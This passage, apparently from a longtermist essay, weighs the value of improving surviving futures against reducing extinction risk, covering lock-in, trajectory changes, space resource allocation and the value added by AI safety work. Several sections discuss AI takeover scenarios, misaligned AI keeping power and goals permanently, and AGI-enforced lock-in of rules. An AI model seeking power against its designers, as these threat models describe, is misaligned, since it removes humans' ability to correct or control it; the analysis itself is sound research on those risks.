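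Filling the other galaxies with happy people might not be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the very best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than nearly all others. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but they add that uncertainty about the size of the gap raises its expected size. If they are right, a near-best future requires most resources to go to almost exactly the right use.

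Linear views rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. This uncomfortable consequence is one reason to think value has an upper limit, and such a limit might seem to make a great future easy to reach.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can change the total only slightly, because it is probably one of a vast number of civilisations. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough change, so in practice the view behaves like a linear one.

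The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. As an illustration, let a civilisation with x star systems of common-sense utopia be worth x / (1 + x). One system is then worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9, and 10²² of them, roughly the number of stars within reach, are worth almost exactly 1. Scale is no longer a difficulty, but harms might be. Suppose the people in that vast civilisation make one star system as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. There are two ways to count it:

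- Someone who values the good and the bad separately, and then subtracts, gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With nine bad systems she gets 0.1, although the bad systems are fewer than one in 10²¹.
- Someone who subtracts the bad from the good first, and only then applies the curve, gets almost exactly 1 in both cases.

Only the second method makes a great future easy to reach, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think it implausible. Under this method, if a million galaxies of horror were exactly balanced by good lives elsewhere, for a total of 0, adding a single star system of common-sense utopia would raise the total to 0.5. If harms have no lower limit, the method can also imply that extinction is better than survival, since a small chance of a terrible future may outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. And any limit on the value of humanity's own contribution can lead someone to prefer one option even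 when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

These are serious objections, but linear views also have implausible consequences. F is also an average over everything a person thinks possible. Someone who is 80% confident that F is 5% and 20% confident that it is 90% should put F at 22% if she averages them directly. With S at 0.8, improving surviving futures then has about 14 times the scale of survival, rather than 76 times.

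Moorhouse and MacAskill dispute this kind of average because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. They point out that in the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged this way would have had to cut the weight she gave to linear views by the same factor, which seems absurd. The two methods they find most plausible give linear views more influence, but they don't insist on this because philosophers have no settled way to compare stakes across moral theories. If someone expects something like a common-sense utopia and is unsure about ethics, F could be close to zero or above a half, depending on the method.

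### Whether people would agree on what is best

A narrow target can still be hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. Similarly, F could be high if most people with power came to the right view of what makes a future good and wanted to act on it. Forethought's essay considers several reasons to expect this and finds all of them weak.

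People already agree about a lot, but mostly about things like health and wealth that help with almost any goal. With better technology they could pursue their ultimate goals directly, and those differ. A life designed for the greatest bliss may contain hardly any preferences to satisfy, so it would look poor to somebody who thinks a good life means getting what you want. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

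Moral progress might continue, but much of it so far has happened because wronged groups protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital workers might not do it either, because engineers could design them never to complain.

Superintelligent advice is a better reason for hope. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and expose faulty reasoning, which might resolve some moral disagreements. If so, F would rise without any special effort, and we would get much of the upside by default.

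Forethought accepts that AI advice would help people reflect, but doubts that they would follow it. It points out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Similarly, someone might buy her partner a birthday present even though she suspects that years of ethical reflection would lead her to spend the money on strangers. These comparisons are plausible, but they involve human advisers and ordinary choices. People might treat an adviser with a long record of being right quite differently.

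A commenter on the summary essay who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals we intend) argued that the questions make little practical difference, because if researchers solve alignment and well-intentioned people control the result, those people can reflect at length and work out the answers later. The response conceded that the work was exploratory and its tractability unclear, and pointed to the last essay in the series for practical consequences. But the commenter's plan depends on who ends up controlling AI, so it already includes a lot of work on F.

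How much agreement to expect also depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, people might learn them and not care because the truth strikes them as alien, or they might avoid learning them because they suspect the truth would be demanding. The critic on the EA Forum objects that Forethought assumes without argument that people would find moral truths by reflection.

If anti-realists are right that there are no objective moral facts, what is best for each of us depends on what we would endorse after thinking it through. MacAskill holds that his case still applies, because a future can fall short of the values a person would have on reflection. Forethought adds that different people would probably reach different values on reflection. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences were best, and nothing outside their own preferences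 could decide it.

But if anti-realism is true, a person who would still be content with a common-sense utopia after reflection is making no mistake, and F could be high by her standards. MacAskill says his own considered preferences would probably be closer to common sense in a world where different minds never converge. His standard for a great future may therefore be lower where agreement is least likely, which weakens the case for a very low F.

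### Trade and threats

People with different values may not need to agree if they can bargain. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought thinks this is the most likely route to a great future, as long as a meaningful share of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to the right view and want to act on it.

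Trade works best between people who want different things. If two groups both value every galaxy equally but disagree about what to fill it with, neither can offer the other something it values less itself, and they may do little better than split the galaxies. The outcome then depends heavily on what share of the people with such large ambitions have the right ones. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose preferences are linear in resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of the right kind, and groups controlled resources in proportion to their numbers, these altruists would hold about 1% of the distant galaxies. On a linear view, F would then be around 1% before any gains from trade.

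By Forethought's figures, today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year. Greater wealth might still increase the share people spend on others, perhaps to most of their money, because a person can enjoy only so many comforts. But future billionaires may want things they can never get enough of, such as a longer life, more copies of themselves, or a grander galaxy than a rival's.

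Threats could do more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob loses whether he gives in or she carries out the threat. Forethought has not studied threats in depth, but thinks even rare threats could destroy most of the value if harms weigh more than goods. A small group that seized power could also exclude people with the right values from bargaining, and a majority might ban the things a minority values most.

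The EA Forum devoted a week to the series in April 2026 (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*), and Moorhouse took questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One reader, James, doubted that the future would be good by default, since people will probably change themselves and their descendants beyond recognition. Moorhouse replied that optimism could still be coherent. Someone might trust the processes that guide the future to find what is truly valuable. They might also want only their own neighbourhood to go well and expect others to avoid anything repugnant elsewhere, or want things that need so few resources that they could trade for them. He thinks these positions are weaker than they look, but "not totally doomed". He also warned that a low score need not mean a bleak future, since a world worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one might still be far better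 than ours.

### Futures run by misaligned AI

So far the comparison has given an AI takeover a value of zero. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He distinguished two ways a universe full of AI systems could be good. The systems might share our preferences, or they might have different preferences and flourish on their own terms.

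The sums change if takeover futures have even a little value. If S is still 0.8, F is still 0.1 and all the catastrophes are takeovers, preventing every takeover gains 0.02 when takeover futures are worth 0, but 0.016 when they are worth 0.02. Raising their value from 0 to 0.02 gains 0.004, as much as cutting the risk of takeover from 20% to 16%. Forethought therefore suggests choosing the goals that developers give AI systems partly so that a system that escaped control would still produce a good future.

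The argument for a narrow target also applies to AI systems. An AI pursuing its own goals would learn, build complex things and satisfy its preferences, and some of that may be good in itself. But it would probably produce much less of what matters than someone who was trying to produce it. The same is true of humans who aren't trying, so the lower F is under human control, the less value a takeover destroys.

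A takeover loses the most value if humans would agree on the right values and AI systems would not. Forethought thinks that both agreeing and neither agreeing are each more likely. If the right values are a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to make everyone agree on them. Agreement would have to come from something else, such as better arguments or the felt quality of good experiences, and that might sway AI systems and aliens too. Otherwise not even humans would agree. In either case the gap between human and AI futures is smaller than it first seems, although a misaligned AI might never do the reflecting that agreement requires.

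People disagree partly because they want to preserve different things. Moorhouse observes that some people think a great future must stay recognisably human. Others, like Dan Faggella with his idea of a "worthy successor", think it must be radically different, perhaps in its inhabitants as well as its values.

### If other life takes our place

The chance that aliens would settle the cosmos in our absence lowered F from 0.1 to 0.077 in the earlier example. To see where that figure comes from, let f be the expected value of a surviving future before we consider aliens, f* the value of the best feasible one, and A the fraction of our resources that aliens would have used without us. Forethought's formula is then

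F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

In the example f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is a half. But the formula subtracts only what humanity takes from the aliens and leaves out what the aliens take from humanity. With an even split, humanity would end up with 1 − A/2 of the resources, so on Forethought's own assumptions the formula should be

F = f(1 − A) / (f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

which gives about 0.069. The top line matters more than the ratio. An average surviving future now adds 0.05 to the value of the universe instead of 0.1, so preventing extinction is worth half as much. If aliens used resources three times as well as we would on average, our survival would add nothing.

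This discount applies to a pandemic that kills everyone and leaves the stars free for aliens. An AI that took over and spread would keep aliens out just as we would, so preventing its takeover is worth 0.075 in the same example. If we set the value of that kind of takeover at zero, as Forethought recommends for such comparisons, the average future is worth 0.075 and the best feasible one 0.75, so F is again 0.1. On Forethought's own assumptions, then, aliens don't lower F on this measure, although Forethought holds that they would.

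### Futures worse than nothing

Factors scored between 0 and 1 can't multiply to a negative number, so this scoring leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. The critic on the EA Forum calls this a major mistake. People might, for example, spread suffering wildlife across space or deny digital minds any moral consideration. Moorhouse says he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep their argument focused, and that he doesn't think they are very unlikely.

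Suppose that 95% of surviving futures are worth 0.1 on average, and the other 5% are worth −1, as bad as the best feasible future is good. F then drops from 0.1 to 0.045. If one surviving future in eleven were that bad, F would be zero, and any greater share would make it negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, for a view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. A one-in-100,000 chance of that future would cancel an F of 0.1.

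Animals suffer on factory farms because people want cheap meat, not because anyone wants them to suffer, and a society that used digital servants might cause suffering on a much larger scale just as carelessly. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz accepted in a 2018 essay that extrapolating the present welfare of humans and animals leaves it unclear whether the future would be good. They still judged that reducing the risk of extinction is good in expectation, partly because future people are likely to care about some of the things we value. MacAskill also expects people to create great harms less often than they miss chances to do good. Neither judgement is based on measured frequencies, and if F is only a few per cent, a small error about the worst futures could make it negative.

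## Which improvements to the future last

The factor of 36 is based on the assumption that people permanently raise F, the value of surviving futures. If a better-run world slipped back after five hundred years, nearly all of a billion-year future would be unchanged, and the improvement would be worth almost nothing compared with a higher chance of survival.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished lasting effects from the other good that people do. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and may slightly speed up her country's development. Occasionally an act also changes the course of civilisation from then on, which Beckstead called a trajectory change. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. The EA Forum post *Past and future trajectory changes* uses the term more narrowly, for lasting changes in how good the future is, excluding those that come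 from preventing a catastrophe. The narrower sense is more useful here because survival already has its own factor.

### Four ways to change the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve whose height is the value humanity produces each year, from now until humanity's end. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the future's length multiplied by the curve's average height. An action is worth the area it adds. A year's value counts the same whenever it comes, and Ord assumes that we can add up the values of different years. This assumption excludes some views on which value has an upper limit, such as one on which each extra life counts for less as the total number of people who will ever live grows.

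He describes four simple changes to the curve:

- An advancement moves the whole curve earlier, so that humanity reaches each point a year sooner, for example.
- A speed-up makes progress permanently faster. With a 1% speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101.
- A gain adds the same fixed amount to every year.
- An enhancement multiplies the value of every year by the same factor.

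Suppose humanity will last a million years, and the value of a year will rise in a straight line from 1 unit now to 9 units at the end. The average year is worth 5 units and the whole future 5 million. The table shows what each change adds in this future, in one where the same rise takes ten million years, and in one that lasts a million years but where the value of a year rises ten times as much, from 1 to 81.

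| Change | Original future | Ten times as long | Rises ten times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Speed-up of 1% | 40,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 410,000 |

Moving the curve a year earlier replaces one year at today's level with one at the final level, so the value of an advancement doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. The value of a gain grows with the length of the future but not with its richness. Ord suggests that a permanent improvement in the lives of animals on Earth might be a gain, since it would be worth no more if people also settled other planets. Only speed-ups and enhancements grow in value with both length and richness.

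These figures assume that the end date is fixed, as it might be if the Sun's death ended humanity. If humanity ends because of something people do, such as inventing a dangerous technology, faster progress may bring the end sooner. If it does, the advancement loses 1 unit and the speed-up loses about 49,500. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* bases a separate argument about whether progress is good on this sensitivity to the end date.

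A higher chance of survival works like an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of the whole future. The one-year advancement is worth as much as raising that chance by 1.6 millionths of its present level. Ord thinks raising it by that much would be much easier than advancing all of progress by a year. So work on F can rival work on survival if it produces something like an enhancement.

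### Would it have happened anyway?

Many apparent enhancements only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. If a scientist makes a discovery that others would have made twenty years later, the world is better for those twenty years. Ord points out that at least five regions invented farming independently, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet was invented only once, so it may have been a real speed-up.

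An improvement loses almost all its value if it would have happened later anyway. Suppose people bring about the 1% enhancement now, but later generations would have made the same improvement in a thousand years. It then adds about 10 units instead of 50,000.

MacAskill judges the long-term effect of a change by its significance (how much better the world is while the change lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on the action in question). A change that scores near zero on any of these has little long-term value. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses similar conditions but adds that the effect on the future's value must be predictable. For example, whether America or China dominates the world after advanced AI arrives might matter for millions of years, but someone who can't tell which would be better has no reason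 to push either way.

Preventing extinction easily passes the contingency test, because nobody can bring humanity back later. Ord thinks the test is a serious challenge for enhancements, and that the best candidates for passing it are changes made just before something becomes permanent. If the values that guide humanity will one day be fixed, improving them beforehand could matter for as long as humanity lasts.

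### How advanced AI could make things permanent

Nothing in human affairs has stayed fixed for long, and Forethought attributes this to limits on people's power. Rulers die and can't choose what the next generation will value, and no institution reliably carries out its founders' wishes. New technology, natural disasters and foreign rivals disrupt what rulers and institutions build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might remove many of these limits.

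*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Forethought adopts this definition. A locked-in feature can still change. A regime might change its laws every decade and still have settled which kinds of future are possible.

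Their main mechanism is a set of rules that AI enforces. As Forethought summarises it, a dominant government would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would put the AGI in charge of the police and army, or build police and military robots that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. Copies of the AGI in several places would protect it from accidents. Whenever its successors had learned enough that their goals might have drifted, the government could reload the original and ask it to check them. This would be like asking James Madison what he meant by a clause in the American constitution.

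Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to be sure of their goals. All of this depends on people being able to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If they never learn how, rules enforced by AI may still become permanent, but nobody will have chosen them.

People's values could also last longer. If Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, he could have made every official and soldier a copy of himself. Even without copies, future rulers may be able to design the minds of their subjects. Forethought observes that a dictator with such subjects would need no secret police, because nobody would want to rebel. A free society could also entrench its values by accident, if parents and companies designed every new mind to agree with the morality of the day.

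Concentrated power could make lock-in more likely. A world government has no foreign competitors, and a dictator can avoid hearing arguments against his views. Forethought also thinks that short-lived power can grow into permanent power, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure their power for another twenty, and then for forty.

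The idea works only if the leaders' hold on power keeps getting more secure. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, the first stage lasts ten years, and each later stage is twice as long as the one before. They then have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but only a 6% chance of lasting a billion years. If they instead halve the risk at every stage, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. Because the stages double in length, the yearly risk would have to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time. Better surveillance and AI advice might allow that at first, but nobody knows whether it could continue.

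The way stars are first divided among groups could last even without a dictator to enforce it. Stars are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi mention that targets are hard to hit across light years, and that defenders could use dust clouds as shields or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker came for. If defence stays this easy, whoever owns the stars at the start could keep them forever. Later trade would change who owns what, but each group's bargaining power would still depend on what it first held.

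Space settlement could begin soon after a rapid advance in AI. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. But the claim that defence would win in space is a judgement about weapons nobody has invented, and on Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways to overcome them.

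### The objection that effects wash out

Many longtermists think that the effects of everything we do, except on survival, will eventually disappear, leaving the distant future as it would have been. If something has a probability d of undoing an improvement each year, the improvement lasts 1/d years on average. If d is 0.1%, which would be remarkable stability for any human institution, the average is 1,000 years. In the million-year example, the 1% enhancement would again be worth about 10 units instead of 50,000.

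Ord suggests counting a change as lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future. To meet that threshold, d would have to be below about one in 100,000 per year for a million-year future, and below about one in 100 million per year for a billion-year future.

No ordinary law or custom comes near that. But a constant d may be the wrong model, because it leaves out the possibility that the world will settle into a lasting state. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot and stays there. Suppose there is a 99% chance that d is 0.1% for ever and a 1% chance that the improvement becomes permanent. Over a billion years, the improvement lasts about 10 million years in expectation, almost all of which comes from the 1% chance. Averaging d first would give 0.099%, and a lifetime of about 1,010 years.

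The case for lasting improvements therefore depends on the chance of lock-in. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Forethought expects the variance of the future's value (how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity. Nobody has a track record of making such judgements. Even if the variance does fall, people working now may not have been able to change the outcome, or known which outcome to aim for.

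People in power have tried to make their position permanent. Forethought gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. It may be easier to permanently destroy a set of beliefs than to permanently establish one, since the Catholic uniformity the crusade was meant to protect lasted only until the Reformation.

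### Can later events undo a gain in survival?

Humanity could survive this century and go extinct in the next, so the benefit of preventing extinction can be temporary too. If each later year carries a probability h of extinction, preventing extinction now adds 1/h years of civilisation on average. An improvement to civilisation lasts until something undoes it or civilisation ends. If something undoes it with probability d each year, the improvement lasts 1/(d + h) years on average.

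| Yearly chance of extinction (h) | Yearly chance of losing the improvement (d) | Average years a rescue adds | Average years an improvement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 909 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 909 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Later extinction would cut short the benefits of both preventing extinction now and improving the future, but improvements can also wear off, at rate d. If the extinction risk in later centuries, h, is high, the wearing off of improvements matters little. But almost all the expected value of the future lies in worlds where h falls close to zero, and there an improvement can last as long as the benefits of preventing extinction only if d also falls close to zero. The two should therefore be discounted at the same rate only if the improvement is locked in.

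An improvement can have greater scale than reducing the risk of catastrophe even if it has only a modest chance of becoming permanent. In the running example, with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising every surviving future to full value was worth 36 times as much as removing all risk of catastrophe. If the improvement had a one in 36 chance of lasting (about 3%) and were worthless otherwise, the two would be equal in scale.

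Preventing extinction also achieves less than it seems to, because other civilisations might take our place. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that this might make preventing extinction 75% less valuable. This figure assumes that another species on Earth and alien settlers each have an independent 50% chance of replacing us, and that either would do as well as we would.

Preventing AI takeover is even harder to justify for someone who believes that only extinction has lasting effects. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so preventing takeover would change who runs the future but not whether civilisation continues. MacAskill and Assadi conclude in *Beyond Existential Risk* that such a sceptic has a reason to protect civilisation of some kind, but no reason to work on AI alignment.

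She could reply that a takeover is different because the AI would keep its power and goals forever. But then she accepts that values can be locked in, and must explain why only bad ones can be. She might say that a victorious AI would have fixed goals and the power to impose them, while people trying to improve the world usually have neither. This is a good reason to expect the effects of most reforms to fade, but it doesn't apply to reforms that shape the goals of powerful AI systems or the distribution of power.

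### Two candidates for lasting improvement

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill accepts that the case for this kind of work depends on the concrete actions people can take, and he describes his own suggestions as only potential actions at this stage. Two of the most plausible concern the values of AI systems and the ownership of space.

Developers already decide how their AI systems should behave, and someone could persuade them to build in more concern for animals, say, or more willingness to question users' moral assumptions. By default this change wouldn't last, because companies replace their leading models within months and the next model need not share the last one's values. It would last if developers carried the same values into each new generation, or used each model to train and check its successor. It would be most likely to last if an AI with those values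 came to enforce laws or command armies, and its original version remained available for comparison.

The same conditions would also preserve mistakes. Forethought counts a method for revising one's values among the values that can persist, so developers could try to pass on a habit of moral reflection instead of a list of conclusions. That might lower the risk of entrenching an error, but it makes the long-run effect harder to predict. Some improvements may also not be contingent on work done now, because customers and governments may demand decent behaviour from AI systems anyway. The improvements that depend most on steering work are probably those that few customers would ask for, such as concern for beings that can't advocate for themselves.

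Rules for allocating space resources could also last, in their case because owners would be able to defend what they held. If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, the group that is most powerful when settlement begins will own almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Giving every country or person a share would spread ownership more widely, making it more likely that some owners have good values.

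On the linear view of value in the previous section, people with the right values might hold about 1% of the distant galaxies, which would put F at about 1%. With S at 0.8, a better rule that raised their share to 2% would increase the expected value of the future by 0.008, while removing all risk of catastrophe would add only 0.002. The better rule would therefore match removing all risk if it had a one in four chance of lasting.

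A treaty on settling space would last only if it were in force when the first spacecraft left, if defence were easier than attack, and if the strongest country couldn't simply ignore it. A country with a large lead in AI might ignore a treaty signed today, since it would have little to fear from the other signatories. Its leaders might still keep to the treaty if it had already shaped what their own citizens and allies expected, or if AI systems on all sides enforced it.

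MacAskill and Assadi also suggest temporary measures, such as a ban on claiming resources beyond the solar system, or clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. A temporary ban can have permanent effects if it leaves the decision to a wider group of people, or to people who have had longer to think. It has no permanent effect if it expires before anyone can reach other stars and the same few governments then divide them up as they would have anyway.

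## The value of advanced AI and the value added by safety work

Ord asks whether a change to history would have happened anyway, and the same test applies to the medicines and wealth that people hope to get from AI. The claim that AI could cure diseases and end poverty is about the value of AI, but someone deciding whether to work on AI as a cause needs to know how much better that work would make the future. If companies will develop the cures anyway, the cures are a reason to welcome AI but are not part of the value added by safety work.

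### Four futures to compare

Comparing four futures keeps these claims apart:

- N is the value of a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI.
- A is the value of the default path, on which companies build advanced AI and everyone already working on safety carries on.
- W is the value of the path with the extra work that someone is assessing.
- B is the value of the best path that people could reach by solving the problem.

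N, A, W and B are expected values on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The value of AI is A − N, the value of the extra work is W − A, and the scale of the problem is B − A.

In the running example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so A is 0.08. If N is 0.03, AI is worth 0.05. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the value of the path to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. A project that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.001. Crediting that project with the value of AI itself would overstate its worth by a factor of 50.

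B is 0.10 if we define the problem as preventing catastrophe and 1 if we define it as making the whole transition go well, which gives the second problem a scale of 0.92. Someone who doubts that people could do so well might set B at 0.19, with S at 0.95 and F at 0.2, which would give a scale of 0.11. But if she lowers B because the work is hard, she shouldn't also lower her estimate of solvability for that reason, or she will count the difficulty twice.

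A already includes the effects of existing safety work. If the chance of survival would be only 70% without that work, today's safety researchers together add 0.01. A newcomer adds the value of whatever work the others would have left undone, not an average share of that 0.01.

### When the world would be better without AI

The 0.03 figure for N is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate N. A 60% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 0.05 would produce 0.03, but so would many other pairs. Without advanced AI, humanity would face nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics with less help, and might never be able to settle other stars. It would also have more time to grow wiser, and no AI could seize control. Depending on the weight given to each consideration, N could be close to zero or higher than A.

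| N | Value of AI on the default path | Value of AI with all catastrophe risk removed | Gain from removing the risk if AI arrives anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column is the same in every row because W − A does not depend on N. As long as AI is coming anyway, two people can disagree about whether it is good for the world and still agree about the value of making it safer.

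N matters if people could choose not to build advanced AI. When N is 0.09, building AI is worse than not building it at a 20% risk of catastrophe, but better once the risk falls below 10%. When N is 0.12, even perfectly safe AI would leave the world worse off unless F also rose above 0.12, and preventing AI permanently would gain 0.04, twice as much as removing all the risk. A ten-year pause wouldn't achieve that gain, because AI would still arrive afterwards.

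Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, objects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to treating the matter as a choice between having AI and not having it. He recalls that people used to ask whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as though the odds were fixed. He thinks developers and governments can change the odds, so we should also ask how to build AI. Whether to build AI depends on comparing A with N, and how to build it depends on comparing W with A. He is right that the second comparison matters however the first turns out. But a good answer about how to build AI doesn't show that building it is wise, as the last row of the table illustrates, and the head of an AI company has an interest in moving past the question of whether to build it.

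### The benefits people expect

In an earlier essay about the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress within five to ten years of its arrival.

He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how fast these discoveries come, since the same few researchers often make several of them. Biologists had also known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be a general tool for editing genes. Plentiful AI researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times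 as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

From this he predicts that medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% economic growth a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, before allowing for population growth. China's income per person is around $13,000, so reaching it would take at least the full ten years.

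Amodei calls all of this guesswork, and says his list of medical advances doesn't come from any rigorous method. He also sells AI, and admits that companies that talk about its benefits can sound like propagandists. Qureshi, who doesn't sell AI, is more cautious about growth. She thinks there is a decent chance it will become explosive, but says bottlenecks could stop new ideas from turning into output.

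His claims have since become more definite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Yet in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. A drug entering that process in 2028 would reach patients in 2035 or 2036, at the end of his ten years. He expects drugs with larger effects to need smaller trials, and he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He warns that without such reforms, the number of new drug candidates would overload the system.

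Even if we accept these predictions, we can't get the value of A from them. *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what could happen if everything goes right, so it is closer to a description of B. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls it a dream of a civilisation that had dealt with the risks and used AI with skill and compassion. The default path also includes futures in which people fail to do these things.

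We also can't credit AI with everything on the list, because Amodei defines the progress as what human biologists would have achieved on their own over the next 50 to 100 years. The cures would therefore arrive in N too, only later. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* similarly assumes that there is a good chance of eventually solving problems like poverty and disease as long as civilisation continues. Amodei says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he thinks would eliminate most cancer this century without AI. At that rate, the death rate would be about 78% lower in 75 years, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%.

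If all future people count, earlier cures can make up only a little of A − N, since a few decades hardly matter in a future of a billion years. Nearly all of the 0.05 would have to come from AI's effects on whether humanity survives and how good the long-run future is. Earlier cures could be a large part of AI's value only on a person-affecting view.

Larger benefits raise F, which makes safety work more valuable. Suppose we learn that AI will do a fifth more good than we thought, so F rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The value of AI then rises from 0.05 to 0.066, and the value of one percentage point of survival rises from 0.001 to 0.0012. The larger benefits should therefore raise our estimate of the safety project's value by a fifth and no more.

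### What companies will supply anyway

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explains why Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. He thinks market forces are so strong that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. The risks, by contrast, depend heavily on what people do. On this view, most of the benefits are already part of A, and extra work can raise W above A mainly by reducing the risks.

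Amodei says "many" of the benefits, not all. Markets are good at supplying things that buyers can afford, such as cancer drugs for rich countries. They sometimes reach the poor too, and he points out that mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without charity. But income per person there is about $2,000, compared with about $75,000 in the United States. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says even this would take a huge effort by charities and governments. He describes the dream scenario for growth as something people would have to work for.

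Suppose a set of new medicines would do 100 units of good if everyone who needed them got them, and companies would deliver 60 of those units by themselves. A campaign that raises this to 70 has done 10 units of good. It can't take credit for the other 60, and neither can a funder who paid for research that a drug company was about to do.

Companies will supply some safety as well. An AI assistant that ignores its instructions loses customers, so its developer has a reason to fix it. Amodei hopes to strengthen this incentive by getting AI companies to compete on safety. But Qureshi points out that AI companies want to make money and move quickly, and would suffer only part of the harm they risk causing. Their incentives are therefore probably weakest for preventing disasters that would mostly harm other people. Extra safety work adds most where companies have the least reason to act. If someone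 spends a year fixing a flaw that the developer would otherwise have fixed a month later, that year of work only gets the flaw fixed a month sooner.

### When safety work unlocks the benefits

So far AI has arrived whether or not anyone made it safe. If its benefits depend on safety work, the work deserves much more credit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), includes the benefits in his definition of success. He sets two goals:

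- *Safety* means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power against the intentions of their designers and users and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- *Benefits* means getting access to the main good things that superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task, could do for us.

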